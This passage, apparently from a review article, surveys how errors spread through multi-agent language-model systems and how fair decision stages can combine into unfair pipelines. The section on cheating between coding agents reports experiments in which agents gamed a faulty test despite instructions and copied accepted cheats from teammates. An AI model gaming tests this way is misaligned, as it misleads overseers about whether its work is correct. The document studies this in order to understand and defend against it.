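The 89.3% also makes the last handoff look worse than it was. Singh and Pawar interpret it to mean that errors are almost impossible to recover after they become part of a narrative. But by that point the earlier corrections had removed most of them, so the last check had few left to find. Dividing the share of errors that each check flagged by the share still present gives a less extreme picture:

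| Handoff | Still present | Flagged, of all errors | Flagged, of those present |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Researcher to Analyst | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst to Writer | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer to Reviewer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

Errors were harder to catch in prose, but the last check still flagged more than four in ten of those that remained. Singh and Pawar advise organisations to spend most on the first check. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it didn't test the first check alone. After that check, 70.2% of the errors were still present, and the second check may have helped by flagging them again.

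### Predicting a system's error from its agents

If each handoff changes an error in a regular way, measurements of single agents should predict what happens to the whole system. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this with a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). They ran a system twice on the same question, once normally and once with an inserted error. A language model then scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs.

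An agent's input may combine the original question with messages from several other agents, so an upstream error can make up a large or small part of it. The agent may then repeat the error, weaken it or correct it. REPA estimates these two effects separately:

x_in = A f

x_out = M x_in

Here f is the change in everything that feeds into the agent, x_in is the change in its assembled input, and x_out is the change in its output. A describes how the input is assembled, and M describes how the agent processes it. Both are matrices (tables of numbers) because REPA tracks four kinds of error at once (factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance), and one kind can lead to another.

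For a single kind of error, A and M are ordinary numbers. Suppose A is 0.8 and M is 0.5 for each of two agents in a row, and the original error is 0.5. The error changes the first agent's output by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the second's by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. If the error reaches the last agent by several routes, REPA adds the contributions from each route.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of agents. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean it ranked every test condition correctly. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original error and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the effects. Its average error was 0.22–0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25–0.26 for direct regression. REPA can therefore help a designer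 find the most vulnerable arrangement, but not estimate how much damage an error will do.

The scores behind these predictions have two weaknesses. The model that assigned them had access to information about the inserted error, although it was instructed not to use this as evidence. The scores also measure how much an answer changed, and a changed answer isn't always wrong.

A separate test measured the accuracy of the final answers. When every agent that read the shared input received the same factual error, accuracy fell by an average of 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2–4 points. The other agents apparently made up for most errors that reached only one agent, but had little to correct an error they all shared. A clinic that gives several models the same faulty transcript would be in the worse of these two situations.

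REPA can also guide repairs. In one test, Yu and colleagues disabled some agents and let each repair method restore only one. Restoring the agent REPA selected raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the undamaged system's 0.32.

### How many failures arise between agents

Experiments with inserted errors can't establish how often handoffs cause failures in ordinary use. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines failures that occurred without inserted errors. Human experts studied 150 traces, or records of complete runs, and developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). A language model then used it to classify failures in a larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems for coding, mathematics and general tasks.

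MAST has 14 types of failure in three categories. System design accounted for 44.2% of the failures, including agents repeating steps or failing to recognize when to stop. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3%, and missing or faulty verification for 23.5%. In a subset of 210 traces, the share due to misalignment between agents was slightly higher, at 36.9%.

The figure of 32.3% overstates how many failures came from lost information:

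| Failure between agents | Share of all failures |
|---|---:|
| An agent's actions didn't match its reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent drifted away from the task | 7.4% |
| An agent didn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| An agent restarted the conversation | 2.2% |
| An agent ignored another's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withheld information | 0.85% |

The most common type of failure can occur within a single agent. Only three types (not asking, ignoring and withholding) clearly involve information that failed to reach or influence another agent, and together they make up about 10% of all failures. The true share may be higher, because an annotator can easily see a repeated step but may not notice that a doubt or source was left out. Some verification failures may also have begun as errors that an earlier handoff made hard to detect.

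A later classification, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), focuses on messages between agents. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same communication problems occur in successful runs.

### Results with stronger models

Most of these studies used models that are no longer among the strongest. Cemri and colleagues analysed systems that ran on GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, but its percentages match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal place, so they can't show whether the pattern has changed. The agents in the Snowball experiments ran on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and REPA's tests used only Qwen models of up to 122 billion parameters.

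The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement when no error was inserted. Its accuracy still fell by 21–33 percentage points in the six multi-agent arrangements when all the agents received the same false information.

Jiao and colleagues provide the best evidence of improvement. Seven of the twelve models they tested presented between 29% and 96% of the weakly sourced claims as established. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented none of them as established, and usually still accepted claims that had good independent sources. But Sonnet's result depended on the wording of the original source. When the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations revealed the shared origin, Sonnet accepted most of the weakly sourced claims, while GPT-5.5 and Opus still distinguished one source from two.

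A more capable model can also make a handoff more dangerous. In the 2026 study *MAS-FIRE*, researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally. Systems running on GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness to this fault, while those running on DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn (2026), who summarises the study in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, attributes the gap to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones.

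## How the arrangement of agents spreads or contains an error

In a straight chain that runs once, an error can only move downstream. When agents read one another's messages, an error can reach the same agent by several routes and return to the agent that made it. How far it spreads then depends on which agents read which messages and how careful each agent is.

### A contagion model of error

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt a model of infectious disease to teams of agents. They follow a single false claim over several rounds of messages. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or relies on it. The model has three inputs:

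- b is the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one agent that has already adopted it.
- d is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for example because a check exposes it.
- A is a matrix that records who reads whom. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j, and 0 otherwise.

If agent i holds the claim with probability sᵢ, its probability in the next round is

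sᵢ′ = (1 − d)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − bAᵢⱼsⱼ)].

The term (1 − d)sᵢ covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it. The rest covers an agent that adopts it in this round. The product is the probability that none of the agents it reads persuades it, assuming each has an independent chance of doing so.

While few agents hold the claim, its share of the team changes in each round by a factor of about

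1 − d + bρ(A).

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, which is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. If every agent reads k others, ρ(A) equals k. The claim spreads at first if the factor is above 1, that is, if

bρ(A) > d.

Suppose three agents discuss whether a patient's insurance covers a scan. Each reads the other two, so the spectral radius is 2. If b, the chance of picking up a false claim from an agent that holds it, is 0.2, the claim spreads whenever d, the chance of dropping it, is below 0.4. If each agent starts with a 1% chance of holding the claim and d is 0.3, that chance rises to about 1.1%, of which 0.7% comes from keeping the claim and about 0.4% from picking it up from the other two. With d at 0.5, the chance falls to about 0.9%, and the claim dies out. A claim that spreads doesn't necessarily reach everyone. When d is 0.3, the full formula levels off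 with each agent holding the claim about 23% of the time.

The spectral-radius condition doesn't apply to one-way chains, where each agent reads only the output of the one before it. The condition describes long-run growth in a team that keeps exchanging messages, but a chain delivers its result after one pass. A chain's spectral radius is 0, so the condition becomes 0 > d, which is never true, even though errors can still spread. If each handoff passes on an error with a probability of 90%, an error by the first of five agents reaches the last with a probability of 66% (0.9⁴). A designer therefore has to follow the error along each route, as Yu and colleagues do in REPA.

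### How well the model fits

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to teams of five agents and ran each arrangement 20 times, with five rounds per run. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected once it repeated the codeword exactly. The table gives their results for three arrangements and the spectral radius calculated from each team's links.

| Arrangement | Spectral radius | Fitted b | Fitted d | Agents infected at the end |
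|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Orchestrator with four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| All agents read one another | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain, even though the chain's spectral radius is 0. The fitted curves are close to the observed ones, but each fit adjusts two parameters to match only four data points. A codeword is also neither true nor false, so the agents had no reason to reject it. The tiny values of d therefore don't show how rarely agents correct a false claim.

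In the model, b describes a single contact and shouldn't depend on the arrangement, but its fitted values range from 0.37 to 0.92. A designer therefore can't measure b in one arrangement and use it to predict how errors will spread in another. Xie and colleagues call the ratio bρ(A)/d a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk. The model is more useful for sorting remedies into those that remove links, those that make agents less ready to accept claims, and those that make corrections more frequent. The researchers' own defence tracks the history of each claim and leaves the links unchanged.

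### Errors that start with the orchestrator

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. They tested teams of three or four agents, some including a reviewer, built with six popular software frameworks. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, and in the sixth 89% had.

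In the two frameworks that use an orchestrator, the infection rate depended heavily on where the notice started. The rate reached 100% in both when the orchestrator had the notice, but only 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other when a worker had it. An orchestrator can therefore contain a worker's error, because other workers never see it directly, but it sends its own errors to all of them. An operator who can check only some messages would do well to start with the orchestrator's.

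These infection rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes. The notice was part of an agent's instructions, which models learn to follow, and nothing in the task contradicted it.

Yu and colleagues gave all agents in a team the same false information. In teams of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model where every agent read every other agent's output, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. With the same model in an arrangement that sent work back for a fixed number of rounds, accuracy fell only from 34% to 28%. Returning work to an earlier agent can spread an error further, but it can also help the team notice it.

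### The right number of links

Removing links slows the spread of errors, but it also exposes agents to fewer opinions. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates when a team can have enough links to be accurate but few enough to limit the spread of errors.

In their example, 32 agents each have a 65% chance of being right, and each takes a majority vote among its own answer and the answers it reads. To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs to read 16 others. If an agent with a wrong claim passes it to each reader 0.04 times on average before a correction, the error multiplies once each agent has more than 25 readers. Any number from 16 to 24 therefore gives 90% accuracy without letting the error multiply. If agents adopt wrong claims twice as readily, the limit falls to 12 readers, and no arrangement meets both requirements.

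The accuracy calculation assumes that the agents make independent mistakes. Agents built on the same model often make the same mistakes, so a real team would gain less from each additional opinion than the calculation predicts.

The safety calculation depends on whether adding links to a team weakens the existing ones. If each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its readers, every new reader weakens the existing links, and the number of links no longer affects whether an error starts to multiply. The fits by Xie and colleagues may reflect a similar effect. Multiplying b by the spectral radius gives 1.34 for the team with an orchestrator and 1.48 for the team in which everyone reads everyone. Agents that read four messages may give each one less weight, but two fits are too few to establish this.

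Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of grok-4.3. When each agent had two neighbours, a planted error spread to an average of 0.67 of them. With four neighbours the average was 1.33, and with five it was 1.67. In every case, one in three of the agents that saw the error adopted it. This result follows almost entirely from the design. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own source and for its neighbour's claim, and the model chose the claim with the higher score in all 420 decisions. The researchers had set the scores so that the wrong claim scored higher for two agents in six. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents to an error, but it can't show how readily agents adopt errors in ordinary work.

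### The 17-fold figure

Kim and colleagues made a much broader comparison, testing nine models in five arrangements on six sets of tasks, a total of 260 configurations after leaving out a model that its developer had withdrawn. Their best-known result is that independent agents, which never see one another's work, "amplify" errors by a factor of 17.2, while an orchestrator limits this to 4.4.

The figure of 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), for example, implies this reading by defining the amplification factor as a ratio of failure probabilities and then citing the figures of 17.2 and 4.4.

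The 17.2 is a trace-level measure. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the text that agents produced during each run, as an indication of how much extra work arose from failures of coordination. They put the task-level factor, the ratio of failure rates, at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give slightly lower values:

| Arrangement | Trace-level factor | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
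|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Debate | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |

Independent agents did fail more often, but by about a fifth. The other arrangements failed about as often as a single agent.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the trace-level factor predicts success after accounting for the model's ability, the number of tools and other properties. The factor had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66). High factors were associated with lower success on tasks that single agents already handled well, but this association was not significant after they corrected for testing many effects at once.

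The analysis uses a single trace-level factor for each arrangement's error propagation across all six sets of tasks, and it treats overhead and efficiency the same way. With only five arrangements to compare, a regression can hardly separate the effects of these properties, so the analysis doesn't prove that error propagation is harmless.

When an orchestrator or other agents checked the work, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% relative to a single agent. The reduction reached 31.4% in financial analysis, where agents could check structured figures. Among independent agents, factual errors rose by 4.6%.

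An orchestrator helped most with omissions, in which an agent failed to use something the team had already established. The rate fell from 15.8–25.2% at baseline to 8.3%. Agents in the hybrid arrangement misread messages, disagreed about tasks or lost track of the shared state in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under an orchestrator alone. Small numerical errors also accumulated more often in the hybrid than at baseline.

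Fewer factual errors didn't lead to more completed tasks on average, partly because all arrangements had the same computing budget, so agents that used more of it for coordination had less left for the work. The effect of an orchestrator depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, it raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone and craft the wall, but a team divided these three steps among several agents and used much of its budget on messages.

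The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Newer models pass that level on many more tasks, so there may now be less reason to add agents.

### Credit decisions that depend on the order of agents

A chain can also give different results when the same agents work in a different order. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with 5,760 invented credit applications, which covered every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes.

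Four agents considered each application in turn, using the same model but different instructions. A consumer advocate looked after the borrower's interests, a data scientist assessed the figures, a regulator checked for fair lending, and a risk manager tried to avoid losses. Each agent saw the application and all the earlier agents' decisions and reasons, and the last agent made the final decision. The researchers tested all 24 possible orders of the agents with two Llama models, and eight of them with a Qwen model.

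| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Spread in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a range of 67% to over 95% for the small Llama model and a spread of 14 points for the large one. The appendix is more reliable because it lists the minimum and maximum for each model, although it also gives the Qwen spread as 21.2 points in one place. The main text mentions a fourth model, Mistral 7B, but the paper reports no results for it.

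Even the smallest spread is too large to be chance, since every order produced 5,760 decisions. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the first agent frames the decision for the others. But changing the order can also change which agent makes the final decision, so the spread alone doesn't prove that the first position matters most.

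The agreement between agents is stronger evidence. In the larger models, agents agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, compared with about 90% and 20% in the small model. Easy applications don't fully explain the high agreement, because with the large Llama model, at least 21.7% of applications must have received a different decision under the most generous order than under the strictest. The agents reached a false consensus on those applications, agreeing on one answer in one order and on the opposite answer in another.

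The paper doesn't establish how much the interaction added to the agents' existing differences. Bajaj and colleagues state that the four roles' approval rates were much closer when each decided alone, but don't give the rates. If the risk manager alone approved 72% of applications and the data scientist alone approved 93%, later agents could produce the observed spread just by copying the first one.

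Bajaj and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which the four agents decided separately and a fifth combined their decisions. This removed the effect of order, although the small model then approved nearly everyone.

They argue that larger models make these problems worse, because agents defer more to a confident and well-written argument. Their results only partly support this. The larger models did agree more and correct less, but order affected them less. The spread fell from 59 points with the small Llama model to 21.7 with the large one, and the standard deviation across orders fell from 19.0 points to 6.1. The comparison also covers only three models, all from 2024, and one task. The two Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

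### Cheating that spreads between coding agents

Newer models provide a better test of how readily agents copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. They were told not to write code that treated the test's input as a special case, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

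Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The label on a cheat was itself an upstream error, because the faulty check had accepted wrong code, and later agents treated that label as permission.

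Before any teammate had submitted work, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence included, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty record when it was left out.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, over several rounds. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one programming problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, so whether this kind of network spreads or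 stops a cheat can depend on the task.

The evidence that neighbours caused the cheating comes from the smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. The comparison between 44% and 2% doesn't prove this by itself, because the number of cheating neighbours depended on how each network developed.

Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where an agent's neighbours also read one another, and 34% in networks with random links, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this difference was real. Under the contagion condition, both kinds of network have the same threshold, because every agent reads six others and so the spectral radius is 6.

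Vaid's results also allow a rough test of the contagion model's assumption that every contact has an independent chance of success. GPT-5.6 Terra cheated in 17% of cases with no accepted cheat in the record and 58% with one. If each further cheat had the same independent effect, three would raise the rate to about 89%, but the observed rate was 68%. For GPT-4.1, one cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%, compared with nearly 100% under independence. Some agents apparently resist cheating however many examples they see, so a model that assumes independence will overestimate the effect of adding links.

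Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. More capable models did not consistently defer more to their teammates. The ranking of models may also depend on the task. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Hu and colleagues also found that agents running on small open models could lead stronger commercial models to cheat.

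Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating, because other agents can still learn from it how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings worked much better if they came before the system accepted a cheat. When an honest agent told the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted. In the large networks, warnings kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, versus 30% without them. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents be able to reverse an acceptance. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also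 help, but Vaid didn't test this.

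## How fair parts can make an unfair whole

Even if every model in a chain passes a test for group bias, the whole chain can still fail. Computer scientists call this problem fairness under composition. Their theorems show what can happen under stated assumptions, so how much the theorems matter in practice depends on how often real systems meet those assumptions.

### Small gaps that multiply

Suppose 2,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. A résumé screener passes 800 people from group A and 680 from group B. Interviewers then accept 400 of the 800 and 289 of the 680. Each stage selects group B at 85% of group A's rate, so each passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process selects group B at only 72% of group A's rate and fails. Even if the ratio were 95% at every stage, the process as a whole would fail after five stages.

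Gaps in accuracy can grow in the same way. If each step is right 98% of the time for one group and 95% for another, all ten steps in a chain are right about 82% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second, so a gap of 3 percentage points becomes a gap of 22. This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. The calculation for selection rates doesn't need that assumption, provided that each rate counts only the people who reached that stage.

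Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, proved a similar result for equal opportunity, the condition that qualified people succeed at the same rate in every group. Let X̂ = 1 if a company interviews a person and Ŷ = 1 if it hires that person. As before, Y = 1 means that the person is truly qualified, and A is the person's group. In a simplified form, the result starts from two ratios, a and b:

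Pr(X̂ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = a · Pr(X̂ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | X̂ = 1, Y = 1, A = 1) = b · Pr(Ŷ = 1 | X̂ = 1, Y = 1, A = 0)

If the company hires only people it has interviewed, then

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = ab · Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0).

Two fair stages make a fair chain when a and b both equal 1. Any chain that filters people meets the requirement that nobody skips a stage. The condition on a is harder to meet, because a concerns people who are qualified for the job, while a screener may look for something else. A skilled person who never had help writing a résumé may be qualified for the job but fall short of the screener's standard for an interview. If such people are more common in one group, the screener can treat all good résumés equally and still be unfair to that group's qualified members.

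Real screeners can differ from the theorem in this way. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the vendor pymetrics, which screened job applicants through online games. It trained each model to distinguish an employer's current staff from random players, so the model picked out people who played like current staff. Employers can rarely check whether playing like current staff means being qualified, because they don't find out how rejected applicants would have done the job.

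### Tests that pass the same people

Suppose two tests each pass half of the qualified people in both groups. In group A, the tests pass the same people, so 50% of qualified people pass both. In group B, the two results are independent, so only 25% do. An auditor who gave each test to everyone would find that each satisfies equal opportunity on its own.

The formula of Bower and colleagues still gives the right answer, because b is calculated only from people who passed the first test. The second test passes all the qualified people from group A who reach it and half of those from group B, so b is 0.5. An auditor therefore has to test the second stage on the people who reach it.

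The overlap can differ between groups even if the tests are unrelated. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example in which everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing a test. In group A, half the people have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If people must pass two such tests in a chain, 62.5% of group A succeed and 56.3% of group B. If they can try twice and need only one pass, 87.5% of group A succeed and 93.8% of group B.

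Overlap matters less when the tests are few and lenient. If two tests each pass 90% of qualified people, between 80% and 90% of those people will pass both, however much the tests overlap.

### People who drop out along the way

A later stage may treat people differently depending on who else is still in the process. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) proves that the resulting unfairness can be arbitrarily large, even when there are only two stages and each passes a fairness test.

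They use a standard called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. If D(u, v) measures how different persons u and v are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, their chances of success may differ by at most D(u, v).

In a small version of their example, a company chooses at random between two ready-made teams, so everyone has a 50% chance of being hired. The company then gives every member a bonus if it hired Team 1, but gives no bonuses if it hired Team 2. The hiring stage gives everyone an equal chance, and the bonus stage treats everyone who was hired equally. Yet a person hired with Team 1 always gets a bonus, while an equally qualified person hired with Team 2 never does.

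An auditor who compares only people on the same team will miss this gap, because these two people are never on the same team. Testing the whole chain would reveal it in this example, but Dwork and colleagues show that average results can hide other differences. One new employee might have a 70% chance of promotion, while an equally qualified colleague has a 70% chance of an offer that guarantees promotion and a 30% chance of one that rules it out. Their overall chances are the same before the offers arrive, but only the first employee still faces uncertainty afterwards.

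The theorem applies when an organisation checks the later stage's fairness only within each selected group, as can happen when managers compare staff within their own teams. For example, a company might always place minority employees with a more experienced mentor and then promote the best performer on each team. The minority employees would rarely be promoted, even if the company meant the arrangement to help them. If the later stage instead applied one individually fair rule to everyone, the final gap between two people could be at most twice D(u, v).

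Dwork and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the first stage gives similar people similar chances of ending up in each kind of team. The first stage's designer needs to know which scoring rules a later stage might use, but not which one it will use.

### Stages with different aims, and biases that cancel

Two stages can each be fair by their own standards but conflict with each other. Dwork and Ilvento describe a university that admits ten students with equal academic records. Two of them can pay the fees, and three have no money at all. If the financial aid office gives every student the same chance of full support, say 40%, the two who can pay are certain to be able to attend, but the three with no money have only a 40% chance. The admissions office considers only academic ability and the aid office treats everyone alike, but attendance depends on wealth.

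Competition has a similar effect. Suppose a job advertiser has an 80% chance of bidding for the attention of each of two equally qualified women. A seller of household goods outbids it 60% of the time for the woman who has just had a baby and 10% of the time for the other. The new mother has a 32% chance of seeing the job advertisement, and the other woman has a 72% chance.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for almost any two competing tasks, some pair of individually fair models will together produce an unfair result. The theorem doesn't show that most models behave this way, but the paper cites a field study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers wanted some groups' attention more. A website could avoid the problem by picking an advertiser at random before considering the person, but it would then show fewer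 advertisements.

Dwork and Ilvento also show that seemingly unfair parts can make a fair system. In an example from Bower and colleagues, a company has 90 applicants from a majority group and 10 from a minority, equally qualified on average, and wants to interview 20 people and hire 2. It interviews minority applicants at three times the majority's rate, so it sees 15 people from the majority and 5 from the minority. It then hires interviewed majority applicants at three times the minority's rate. A test of either stage alone would find a large bias, but on average the company hires 1.8 people from the majority and 0.2 from the minority, which matches their shares of the applicants.

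This kind of balancing corrects group rates but doesn't help the individuals whom an earlier stage wrongly rejected. It also has a limit, since an employer can't hire more than one minority applicant if only one reaches the interview.

### A credit-scoring chain

Bias can also build up before anyone uses a model. *Bias Amplification Chains in ML-based Systems with an Application to Credit Scoring* (Buda, Coraglia and colleagues, 2024) defines a bias amplification chain as a series of steps in designing, training and using a model, each of which may increase bias. Its example has three links: the choice of training data, the difference between those data and the cases the model later handles, and the model's predictions. The paper applies this chain to the German Credit data, a widely used set of 1,000 loan records.

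At the first link, the researchers compared the people in the data with the German population. Women made up 30% of the records and 51% of the population, while people over 60 made up 5% of the records and 30% of the population. These differences are a poor measure of sampling bias because the loan records date from 1973–75 and the population figures from 2024, and because people who seek loans may differ from the population as a whole.

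The third link allows a better comparison because the actual outcomes and the predictions come from the same records. The researchers used a "hazard" score that rises when differences between groups exceed a set tolerance. For age, the score rose 189%, from 0.051 for the actual outcomes to 0.148 for the predictions. For gender, it rose from 0 to 0.167. A score of 0 means only that the difference was within the tolerance, so the model may have enlarged a small gap rather than created one.

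The links can't simply be multiplied like the stages of a hiring process, because the first and third use different measures. Buda and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a method for carrying information about bias from one link to the next.

### Many decision-makers with one model

A person usually has to pass every stage of a chain, but someone who applies to several lenders needs only one approval. If three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of good applicants are rejected by all three. If the lenders share one model, all three reject the same 20%. Researchers call reliance on the same or similar models "algorithmic monoculture".

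*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect by dividing the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if failures were independent. For the three lenders, the result is 20%/0.8%, or 25. A result of 1 would mean no more repeated failure than expected by chance.

They tested whether sharing training data raises this number by training models for related tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job or health insurance. Some sets of models learned from exactly the same people, and others from different people in the same dataset. Sharing data generally led to more repeated failure, though not in every test. Average error rates stayed almost the same, so a test of accuracy would have missed the difference. Comparing racial groups also revealed little of it, because the effect was mainly on individuals.

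Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models adapted from a shared foundation model were less likely to fail the same people than models trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data may have kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

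Developers may also be able to reduce shared failures without losing accuracy, because equally accurate models often make different predictions for the same individual. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes a training method meant to limit the errors that accurate models share.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Monoculture can harm employers as well as applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both, then hires the highest-ranked person still available. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, including the same mistakes.

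Their theorem assumes that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other did. Yet both firms would make better hires on average if they used separate evaluators.

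An example shows how large the effect might be. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.50 for a human evaluator and by 0.46 for the algorithm. A human evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But the two hires are worth an average of 2.472 in total if both firms use the algorithm, and 2.483 if both use their own evaluators.

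The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. The firms would not both choose a less accurate algorithm, and a more accurate one would make the shared ranking better overall. Real firms also hire more than one person, and candidates can decline offers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

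### Repeated rejection in real applications

Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 study is the largest measurement of monoculture in actual hiring. It covers 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. They count an applicant as rejected if pymetrics did not recommend them. Employers made the final decisions but were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

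Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected from all ten. For every number of applications, the rate was higher than independent decisions would produce. One reason is probably that the models used many of the same game results, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days. Different employers also occasionally used exactly the same model, but this affected few applicants.

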